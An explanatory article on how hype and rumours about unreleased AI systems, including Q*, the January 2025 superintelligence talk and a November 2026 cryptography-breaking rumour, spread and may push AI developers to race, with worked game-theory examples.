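# How hype and rumours of AI breakthroughs affect the race among developers

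## What hype cycles, rumours and AI races are

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete partly on what they believe about one another. Some of those beliefs come from published research and publicly available products, and the rest come from talk about systems that outsiders have never seen. In November 2023, the news agency Reuters reported that several researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had written to its board about a powerful discovery, and that some people there thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter, and OpenAI had published nothing about Q*. Researchers elsewhere still spent the following weeks guessing how it worked, largely from its name.

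### Hype, rumour and race

Hype is public expectation about a technology that exceeds what anyone has shown. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype more strictly, as any claim about performance, story about capabilities or description of a system that neither reproducible experiments nor rigorous theory supports. Under this definition, even a correct statement about a secret model may be hype as long as the evidence for it stays secret.

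The other ingredient of hype is urgency. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, describe a rise and then a fall in attention and confidence, and note that promoters dwell on what their followers will lose by waiting. Hype creates pressure to act now, whereas broader visions of the future, such as those of "cyberspace", can stay in the background of a culture for decades.

A rumour is a claim, possibly true, that circulates without a published result or a named source who has seen the work. A race is a competition in which the participants think that being first brings most of the reward, so each one's speed depends on what it believes about the others. A rumour about one developer can therefore change the work of another. Collapsed hopes can lead to an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest in the field. There was one in the 1970s and another around 1990.

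"Developer" here means a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI and Meta also compete in the United States, while Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek are some months behind and release models that anyone can download. The leading American companies also use stronger models internally that they have not released.

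### Three kinds of publicity

News of an AI advance can be a verified result, a company's own announcement or an unconfirmed report. They deserve different amounts of trust.

A result is verified when people outside the developer have checked it, by running the model themselves, repeating the experiment or putting a proof through proof-checking software. This doesn't verify broader claims based on the result. Thais gives the example of a model that scores well on a multiple-choice test and then gains a reputation for understanding language. Even if the score is accurate, it doesn't show that the model understands language.

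When a company announces a result itself, somebody identifiable is accountable for the claim, but the company chooses what to show and usually has something to sell. Thais recalls that Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, described self-driving in 2015 as almost a solved problem, and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said two years later that the industry could achieve it "right now". Both were years too optimistic. Performance figures can also mislead. The Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to get inflated performance claims into its marketing. Thais argues that such claims leave the checking to customers, regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the access to do it. If a model is unreleased, they have no access to it at all.

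An unconfirmed report comes from a leak, an unnamed employee or a hint on social media. Its source may be a senior researcher who watched the experiment or someone who heard about it second-hand, and readers often cannot tell which. Outsiders cannot refute the report either. The developer's silence is consistent with both a real breakthrough that it wants to protect and a baseless story that it sees no reason to answer.

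The same piece of news can start as a leak, then become an announcement and later be tested by outsiders, and investors and rivals can act on it before that test.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how hype rises and falls is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle. Howard Fosdick published a forerunner in 1992 in a small computing magazine, *Enterprise Systems Journal*. His graph shows publicity for an innovation peaking well before it becomes useful to a company's computing department. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn noticed a similar pattern, in which interest in a new technology rose, fell and often vanished, then returned a year or two later. David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about blockchain ventures, traces Fenn's 1995 report *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle* directly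 to Fosdick's graph.

Fenn's chart plots expectations, or in some versions visibility, against time. The line climbs and drops steeply, then rises gently and levels off. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) explain what happens at each stage.

The technology trigger (Gartner now calls it the innovation trigger) is a breakthrough, a public demonstration or a press release that draws attention to a technology, usually while only laboratory prototypes exist. Newspapers then explain how the technology might affect business and society. Companies release the first products, which are expensive and hard to use, and venture capitalists invest.

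At the peak of inflated expectations, the number of suppliers grows, most of them small firms taking advantage of the attention. Many large companies are studying the technology, but few have acted on it. Some early investors sell their stakes. The faults of the first products become visible, and press coverage becomes negative.

In the trough of disillusionment, some early trials fail in public, suppliers merge or close, and the media lose interest, apart from publishing an occasional cautionary tale. Later-stage investors may buy in because stakes in the surviving companies are cheap. These companies keep improving their products with what they learn from the remaining trials.

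On the slope of enlightenment, users learn what the technology is good for, and they need less help using second- and third-generation products. Adoption rises from well below 5 percent of the potential market to roughly 30 percent by the time the technology reaches the plateau of productivity, where mainstream use starts to grow quickly.

Linden and Fenn say that technologies move through the hype cycle at different speeds. A normal technology takes five to eight years, a fast one two to four, and a "long-fuse" technology one or two decades. They put AI in the slow group and also among the "phoenix" technologies, which cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. A few prominent articles, they say, can be enough to restart the cycle for some of these. Otherwise, they claim that most technologies conform to the curve because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology".

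### How many technologies follow the curve

Researchers and investors have checked that claim, mostly against Gartner's own charts, and it has not done well.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and proposed that it adopt a mathematical model so that its analysts could place technologies by measurement. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's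 model.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed the old hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which apparently nobody had done before. He came to believe, in a passage that Gerard quotes, that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Mullany suggests that people think otherwise because they remember old predictions as neater than they were, and because they are surrounded by successful technologies and no longer see the failures. Gerard adds the example of the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having appeared at the peak.

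*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, published by The Economist in August 2024, extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of the breakthrough technologies it traced went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough of despondency, about six in ten did not rise again. If "rising again" means reaching widespread use, these figures imply that only about half of the technologies fell into the trough. Railways and the internet fit the curve. Cloud computing and social media grew without following it, while excitement about carbon nanotubes and the home 3D printer faded and has not returned.

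These are rough estimates. The Economist started from Gartner's placements, which Gartner's analysts make by consensus. Linden and Fenn say that a technology's position in the early phases depends mostly on the level of hype, and that hype counts for less later, once there is information about performance and adoption. The curve therefore combines two different measurements. Its second half also describes, more or less by construction, technologies that turned out to work, so treating the trough as a sign of coming recovery assumes that the technology will work.

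A slump in enthusiasm for AI doesn't mean that a revival will follow, nor does a burst of enthusiasm mean that a slump is due. When The Economist was writing, AI shares were down 10 percent from their peak of the month before, and technologists were consoling themselves with the hype cycle. Investment did recover, but one recovery doesn't establish the curve as a general law, and AI had already been through earlier rounds of hype and despair without reaching the final stage.

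Bareis and colleagues cite Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, who called the hype cycle model a "folk theory". Even a poor forecast can influence how a lot of money is invested if enough managers consult it. Steinert and Leifer criticise the chart but credit it with a strong influence on the technology strategy and investment decisions of large companies.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

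The sociology of expectations studies how beliefs about a technology's future affect people in the present. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. When someone says that a technology could do something valuable, interested funders, companies and regulators translate the general promise into specific targets. Researchers then have money and protection for their work, but also targets to meet. Support grows if they meet them. If they fall short, the backers may tolerate the gap for a while, revise the promise or withdraw, and the process starts again with whatever promise is left.

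Van Lente studied this in three cases: a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the worldwide race for high-definition television, and the rise of membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases through thin barriers. At conferences, the membrane engineers wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. They generally did not start from a problem that needed solving. Each organisation took the others' activity as evidence that the field was real, and its own response became evidence for them. One interviewee told Van Lente that if a university was now writing the history of membrane technology, the field must be something to take into account.

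By 2006 the approach had a name and a body of research, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) presented it in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Its practitioners call expectations "performative", meaning that describing a future can lead people to act in ways that bring it closer. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) points out how far this literature's use of "promise" is from the everyday sense. A promise ordinarily binds the person who made it, but here it can belong to the technology itself, without anyone having made it. The blog's example is a Twitter argument about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. David Keith had described geoengineering as cheap and technically easy, which one scholar counted as a promise. Keith replied that he wasn't sure what kind of promise he was supposed to be making.

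Rumours about AI fit this second sense well. A developer can face demands from investors, or a response from rivals, over a system it has never announced. The expectations can also be negative. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption have done so well in the media.

A promise is also hard to take back once others have accepted it. Bareis and colleagues describe organisations that have made bold claims and must be seen to deliver, which makes it harder for them to admit inconvenient facts or share relevant information. They also note that scientists will reject a vision among themselves and then use it to win money or legitimacy from politicians. Public statements by a laboratory's staff are therefore an uncertain guide to what they believe.

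This account explains behaviour better than Gartner's curve because it doesn't assume a fixed sequence of phases or eventual success. It is still limited, because expectations can attract money and recruits but can't make a technology such as a filter work. Case studies like Van Lente's show how promises change what people do, but not whether the technology arrived sooner as a result, or by how much.

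### Truth, action and speed

Arguments about AI hype often run three separate questions together.

A later publication or product may show whether a rumour was true, sometimes only years afterwards. Sometimes the rumour turns out to be only partly true, since a real project can be much less impressive than people said it was.

A rumour can lead to spending even if it is false, or have no effect even if it is true. Evidence of whether anyone acted on it comes from budgets, share prices, hiring and release dates, and from what the decision-makers said about their reasons at the time. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a company that speeds up after a rumour may have planned to do so anyway.

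The hardest of the three questions is whether publicity made development faster or slower, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. More money does not necessarily speed up development. A rumour might lead five companies to fund the same line of work, pull researchers off a better one, or persuade a smaller rival that it has already lost.

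## How a rumour about an unreleased AI system spreads

Rumours about unreleased models often spread in a similar way. Someone close to a developer drops a hint, and social media accounts that specialise in leaks post it. Bigger accounts repeat the post, a named expert comments, and journalists report the comment. By then a company or a government agency may feel it has to respond. Some steps can be skipped or happen in a different order, but at each one the claim reaches more people and tends to be repeated with fewer caveats.

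### The accounts that trade in leaks

*We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, an Axios article from August 2026, describes how these rumours spread on X, where much of this activity takes place. A leak might begin with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers and a reputation for reliability. Kim Isenberg's account, "Chubby", which has more than 130,000 followers, is usually the quickest to pass such posts on. A writer, an investor or a chief executive then speculates about Chubby's post, and other users respond.

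Some accounts do something closer to reporting. Tibor Blaho, with 39,400 followers, finds traces of new features by taking apart existing software, and TestingCatalog, with 73,000, posts about unreleased models and products. Other people can sometimes check this sort of leak by looking for a model's name in an app's code. The name shows that a company is preparing something, but not how capable that system is.

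In the week that Axios describes, users guessed that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model on some customers' accounts. About a day earlier, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. News accounts passed the theory on with siren emojis. An insider's remark can start a rumour even if the insider wasn't hinting at anything. When an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, some users used numerology to predict when OpenAI would release its Astra model.

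People usually find out within weeks whether a rumour about a release date was true, but a rumour about a secret discovery can remain unresolved for much longer, as happened with Q*.

### Q* and the o1 model

Reuters published its report on Q* on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and just as he was returning to the job. Two people told Reuters that the researchers had warned in their letter of a discovery that could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one of several grievances behind the dismissal. Only one of them described Q* itself. This person said that the model could solve certain mathematical problems if it had vast computing resources, though only at the level of schoolchildren, and that this success had made the researchers optimistic. Reuters could not verify what the model could do.

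The Information, a technology news site, reported on the same day that research led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had produced a model that could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. It said a demonstration had circulated inside the company and the pace of the work had alarmed some safety researchers. Its sources were also unnamed. The two reports supported each other, but readers couldn't tell whether both came from the same few people.

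OpenAI did not deny that the project existed. Its spokesperson said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told staff about the media stories without commenting on their accuracy. An unnamed person familiar with the matter contradicted other unnamed sources about the letter, telling The Verge that the board had never received one and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he called it an "unfortunate leak". In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of WilmerHale, a law firm that had reviewed the dismissal. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

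Many outsiders guessed that Q* combined Q-learning, an established technique for training software by trial and error, with A*, a well-known algorithm for finding the shortest route. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*. He thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt to get models to plan, which every leading laboratory was already working on.

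In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new name, Strawberry. OpenAI released the result that September as o1, a model that works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83 percent of the problems, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model. Rivals had comparable models within months.

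The rumour was therefore right that there was a real project on mathematical reasoning and that it needed a lot of computing power. The claims that had made it world news held up much less well. Nothing about o1 supported the claim of a threat to humanity, and WilmerHale's findings contradict the idea that a discovery led to Altman's removal.

### The superintelligence rumours of January 2025

OpenAI's own staff did much to raise expectations in January 2025. Altman wrote that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and was turning to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. On 19 January Axios reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would announce a breakthrough in "super-agents" within weeks, and that Altman was due to brief US officials on 30 January. The next day Altman replied on X that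 OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence, and told people to "cut your expectations 100x". OpenAI's releases over the next two weeks included two useful products that were not close to superintelligence: Operator, which could use a web browser, and Deep Research, which wrote reports from online sources.

### Why these rumours spread so easily

Altman could reject the January story outright because he had no such system to protect. A half-true rumour is harder to deal with, since correcting the false half confirms the rest. Showing outsiders the model could settle the matter, but it might reveal what the developer wants to keep secret. Many developers say nothing, and people who want an answer read meaning into a project's name, a change to a conference programme or a subject missing from a list of publications.

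Unnamed sources also make it hard to tell how many independent reports support a rumour. Suppose a reader gives a rumour a 10 percent chance of being true, then hears it from three people, each three times as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. If the three learned of it independently, the reader should now put the chance at 75 percent. If two of them are only repeating the third, the reader has just one independent report and should put the chance at 25 percent. An article that cites "people familiar with the matter" rarely gives readers enough information to tell which case applies.

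Several groups have reasons to pass a rumour on. Investors in the developer gain if others come to expect a breakthrough, and so do companies that sell protection for whatever the breakthrough is supposed to endanger. People who worry about AI may have honest reasons to speak up early, since a late warning is useless and a false alarm may only embarrass them. Publishers attract readers straight away by reporting a rumour, and they can accurately say that it exists, or that an agency is looking into it, without checking whether it is true. Checking takes longer and may lead to a duller story.

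A rumour is also more believable when earlier ones have proved true. By late 2026, AI models had solved so many famous mathematical problems, often after some advance talk, that a rumour about a secret mathematical discovery no longer sounded far-fetched.

### The cryptography rumour of November 2026

Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used system from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a key. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could do this, but nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been publishing "post-quantum" standards since 2024 to prepare for such a machine. Several of these rely on problems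 about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The first discovery to become public was about lattices, while the most prominent rumour of November 2026 was about RSA.

There had been some warning that AI would affect cryptography. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that in July Anthropic reported that one of its models had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it. On 22 October, Birch took up a question from the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work for OpenAI, about why cryptography seemed to be missing from a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released. The blog post also mentioned sources who suggested that AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their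 internal models could break important protocols. Birch looked for evidence and concluded that AI had made some progress, but not yet where it mattered most.

According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic shared drafts of new papers on lattice cryptography with the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November. Cryptographers held a closed meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the next day. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), reports that the AI commentator Andrew Curran noticed a change in the meeting's online programme. It had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, but the organisers later shortened the title to "discussion". Curran guessed that Anthropic had made a major theoretical advance.

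Posts claiming that an AI had broken RSA appeared around the same time. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported on 1 December that rumours had been building for two weeks. The timing would fit a leak from the briefings, but it isn't enough to show who wrote the first posts or what they knew.

#### Aaronson's statements

On Wednesday 25 November, Aaronson (2026) repeated part of the rumour under his own name in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post mainly about new AI proofs in mathematics. He wrote that people had been "hounding" him about cryptography, and that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the AI companies had one or more "bombshells" in that area. He was much less confident about what they were, because he had not seen details or heard directly from anyone at a laboratory. He also worried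 that the claims had been mangled through repetition, as in the game of Telephone.

About three hours later, the cryptocurrency publication The Defiant published *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026), which said the rumour was about a fast factoring method at OpenAI or Anthropic. The chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, doubted that anyone had completely broken the encryption, and The Defiant found no public confirmation.

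By Friday 27 November, Aaronson had specific information about a major theoretical breakthrough that the companies would soon release, according to his post *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026). He wrote that it put no current system in imminent danger. He had also heard "endless rumors" about other discoveries that would be dangerous if they were real. He had no specific information about those, but took them seriously because many earlier rumours about mathematics at the companies had proved correct. The post takes the form of an imaginary telephone call from a financial newsletter, whose representative claims to be intellectually curious but wants to know which cryptocurrencies to buy.

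Journalists reported these remarks very differently. EconoTimes published *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) a few hours after Aaronson posted that he was forced to take such rumours seriously. MIT Technology Review emphasised his near-certainty. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), the magazine traced the speculation to his first post, although people were already pressing him about the subject when he wrote it.

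Some real events were easy to confuse with the rumour. Newsroom America lists several that MIT Technology Review thought lent it credibility. A mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. An engineer there had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, which took skill in organising computers but no new algorithm. Google DeepMind researchers had reported that AI agents found two weaknesses in systems using 1,024-bit RSA. The rumour was about RSA-2048, whose keys are twice as long.

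#### The weekend of 28 November

The story reached the general press on Saturday 28 November, when The Guardian reported that AI companies had findings that might upend the security of the entire internet. On Sunday a new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), became public. An Anthropic engineer shared a link to an unpublished statement on the panel's website. Many people online took the panel's sudden appearance as further evidence for the rumour, and 科技日报 noted that its members were largely the people who had attended the MIT meeting. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, said that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some of it completely wrong. He probably couldn't say more, and people were left to decide for themselves which parts were right.

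*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that an AI company might have broken RSA-2048. His post gave a huge audience a second-hand report without indicating whether his sources had heard it independently. Nature also covered the story and explained what a fast factoring algorithm would mean. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Nature that a company with a practical attack should announce that the attack exists, withhold the details and give the world time to change its systems.

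On Monday 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim about RSA-2048. The headline of Tangermann's article presented this as a warning that RSA may have been cracked. The rumour now had an official agency's name attached to it, although an agency can review a claim without believing it.

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported the same day that Anthropic would soon announce something about post-quantum encryption. The subject leaked after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and one of the people briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of a paper's title. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and this one was meant to let him prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it yet. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Michael DeBono used two AI models,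 Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash.

#### The lattice papers

Anthropic released four papers late on 30 November, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One described a theoretical attack, requiring a quantum computer, on the kind of lattice that underlies two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains how this result could be important without being dangerous. If engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security against the new attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even a 302-digit number of quantum operations would fall far short. CIRG thought the attack would probably be improved,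 but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten a real system. It advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. The other papers strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice cryptography that may be harder to attack.

This closely matched Aaronson's description of 27 November. He complained that critics had called him an irresponsible rumour-monger when he had only refused to lie in answer to direct questions, and said he didn't understand why Anthropic had not published as soon as the rumours started. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the rumour-mongering irresponsible the next day. He pointed out that mathematicians had known for 32 years how a quantum computer could break RSA, and that RSA was still in use because no such computer existed.

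For about two days the affair looked like a false alarm. Martin called the claims about RSA false, and on 2 December Axios still described the earlier viral rumours as overblown. The lattice papers showed that one real and fairly harmless discovery lay behind the talk, but they did not show whether the companies had others. Aaronson had written on 30 November that he still couldn't dismiss the more alarming rumours, and 科技日报 noted that Anthropic had not answered them.

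#### The official notices

On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency did not identify the companies or the systems (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*). A separate joint statement said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (quoted in EconoTimes, 2026, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

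Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's guidance that night in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he and his colleagues had been briefed and that the matter was serious. In remarks that Tsai quotes, Prince told readers to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of systems now in use. British officials also confirmed there was an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat.

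In a joint statement on Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government, whose notice of 2 December referred to these findings. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They also brought forward their plans to replace their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

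### The rumour beside the confirmed facts

| What people were saying in November | What was known on 5 December |
|---|---|
| AI companies have important unpublished results in cryptography. | True. Anthropic had the lattice papers, and both companies had found other weaknesses. |
| The discoveries affect encryption in use today. | True of some systems, which neither the companies nor the NSA named. |
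| An AI company can break RSA-2048. | Unconfirmed. Nobody had publicly shown a practical attack. |
| Bank transactions and private messages are in danger now. | Contradicted by the companies and by British officials, who said there was no immediate threat. |

The general claim held up better than the specific one. Aaronson had expected this on 25 November, when he separated his confidence that something existed from his doubts about what it was. Readers who ignored that distinction could wrongly conclude that someone had already broken RSA or, after the lattice papers, that there had never been anything else to find.

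Nobody outside the companies and the government can yet say how the RSA story arose. It may be a garbled version of the lattice result, since a paper about a faster quantum algorithm for lattices could become a story about fast factoring after a few retellings. It may also come from the weaknesses that the companies acknowledged on 5 December. People who had heard about different discoveries could have repeated them as one.

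### Did the rumour cause the official response?

Aaronson wrote his first post on 25 November, the press took it up over the weekend, and the NSA issued its notice the following Wednesday. The rumour and the notice probably had a common cause, although this order suggests that bloggers and journalists forced the authorities to act. Discoveries at the companies led to confidential briefings, which gave the government a reason to act and also increased the number of people who might talk.

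Anthropic shared the lattice papers with the government on 16 November, nine days before Aaronson's post. The companies said they were deliberately withholding the exact dates for the other weaknesses. Since they found these over "recent months" and reported them promptly, officials very likely knew about them before the rumour took off, though outsiders can't confirm it. The NSA gave the companies' disclosures and the existing concern about quantum computers as its reasons.

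The move to new encryption was also well under way. Sabin notes that in March Google had already brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029, a year ahead of most organisations' target. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's own rules for national security systems had a deadline of 1 January 2027, so the agency had reason to issue a reminder in December anyway.

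The rumour may still have affected the timing of the disclosures. The companies were consulting the government about what to disclose and when, and it is harder to stay silent when newspapers are reporting that the internet's encryption may have failed. 科技日报 asked whether the discoveries would have come out promptly without Aaronson's posts. The lattice papers probably would have come out within a few days of when they did, because Anthropic had already circulated drafts and Aaronson had heard that a release was near. There is no similar evidence about the joint statement of 5 December. In that statement, the companies carefully distinguished the new weaknesses from the lattice papers, which suggests that they were at least partly responding to public confusion.

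The German review is a much clearer case of officials acting on the rumour. The Federal Office for Information Security announced that it was examining the claim that someone had broken RSA-2048. No company had made that claim, so the office's experts were examining something people had been repeating to one another.

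## Why a rumour can change what a rival does

Germany's security office could ask its experts to investigate the RSA rumour. A rival developer usually can't check such a story but still has to decide whether to work faster. Economists were modelling patent races in the 1970s, and later researchers adapted the idea to weapons and AI. In most of these models, a competitor speeds up when doing so would greatly improve its chance of winning. A rumour can change the competitor's estimate of that benefit even if nobody's technology has changed.

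### A worked example

Suppose a developer values winning at 100 and losing at zero. It can work at its normal pace or go fast, which means testing less and releasing sooner. It subtracts 15 for going fast, its own estimate of the added risk of an accident, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. It doesn't know whether its main rival is far from finishing or close.

If the rival is far off, the developer will probably win anyway. Speed raises its chance from 0.90 to 0.95, which is worth 5. If the rival is close, speed raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.50, which is worth 30. Let p be the probability, in the developer's opinion, that the rival is close. Speed is then worth, on average,

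5(1 − p) + 30p = 5 + 25p.

The expected gain from speed exceeds the cost of 15 when p, the probability the developer gives to its rival being close, is above 0.4. A developer that starts with p = 0.2 expects to gain only 10 from speed, so it keeps to its normal pace. If a rumour raises p to 0.6, the expected gain becomes 20 and the developer rushes. If the rumour was false and the rival is far off, the developer has spent 15 to gain 5.

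A rumour doesn't have to be very convincing to change a developer's pace. To lift p from 0.2 to the threshold of 0.4, it only needs to be about 2.7 times as likely to circulate if the rival is close as if the rival is far off. Lifting p to 0.6 would take a ratio of six. But a rumour that lifts p from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change the developer's pace, because the developer was already going fast. This is one reason to doubt that Q* changed much at rival laboratories. If LeCun was right that they were all working on planning already, the news gave them little reason to speed up or slow down.

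Now suppose the rival is either distant or has almost won. Against a rival that has almost won, speed would raise the developer's chance of winning only from 0.02 to 0.05, which is worth 3. If p is now the probability that the rival has almost won, speed is worth 5(1 − p) + 3p, or 5 − 2p. That is at most 5, which is not enough to make the developer rush, and a rumour of a breakthrough raises p and makes speed look even less worthwhile. In what economists call the discouragement effect, a follower invests less because the leader seems too far ahead to catch. The developer in this example only declines to speed up, but if it could save money by slowing down or leaving the race, the same rumour might persuade it to do that.

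| The rival's position | Chance of winning at normal pace | Chance of winning at high speed | Value of the improvement | Value after the cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from finishing | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | −10 |
| Close | 0.20 | 0.50 | 30 | +15 |
| Almost finished | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3 | −12 |

Real rumours rarely make clear which row applies. "They have a breakthrough" could describe a rival that is slightly ahead or one that is about to finish. Even a developer that has ruled out a distant rival should go fast here if it sees at least a 45 percent chance that the rival is only slightly ahead. Uncertainty about the size of the lead tends to favour rushing, because speed is worth ten times as much against a rival that is slightly ahead as against one that has almost won.

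### How a rush can confirm the other side's fears

The figures for a close rival make most sense if that rival is also going fast. Two evenly matched developers should each have a 0.50 chance of winning when they work at the same pace. If only one goes fast, its chance might be 0.80 and the other's 0.20.

If both developers keep to the normal pace, each can expect 50. If both rush, each can expect 35, which is 50 minus the 15 that each loses by rushing. If only one rushes, it can expect 65 and the other can expect 20. Each therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which two parties each do what is individually best and both end up worse off.

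A false rumour can start a rush between two developers that were both content to go slowly. Suppose A hears that B has a breakthrough. A hires more people, buys more computing power and brings a release forward. B sees this but doesn't know the reason. B knows that it has no breakthrough, so it may suspect that A has one. If B initially put the probability that A was close to finishing at 0.2, and thinks A is four times as likely to behave this way when it is close as when it is not, B's estimate rises to 0.5 and B starts to rush as well. A then takes B's haste as evidence that the original rumour was true.

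Both developers have reacted sensibly to what they saw, and each now has more evidence for its fear than at the start. The fear also becomes more accurate over time, because a rival that is working faster is getting closer. Anyone who later sees both companies hurrying could easily conclude that the rumour was at least partly true.

B could deny the story, but A has no way to check the denial. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, list trust among the things that help companies hold back together. It also helps if a company gains little by rushing alone and loses little by holding back alone. In the example those amounts are 15 and 30, so a modest loss of trust is enough to start a race. Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, and they warn that treating companies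 as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

### Patent races and the discouragement effect

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical companies pursuing the same invention. Each makes one investment, which determines its chance of success per unit of time, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When more companies compete, each invests less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average because more companies are trying. If two companies each have about a 10 percent chance of success per year, the first discovery takes five years on average, compared with about three years for four companies at 8 percent each. The companies also waste money by duplicating one another's work, and too many of them enter.

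In this model, a company that learns of stronger competition invests more if its own rate of success is higher than its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate, and less if its rate is lower. A dominant developer might therefore respond to a rumour about a newcomer by spending more, while a small one might drop some of its plans.

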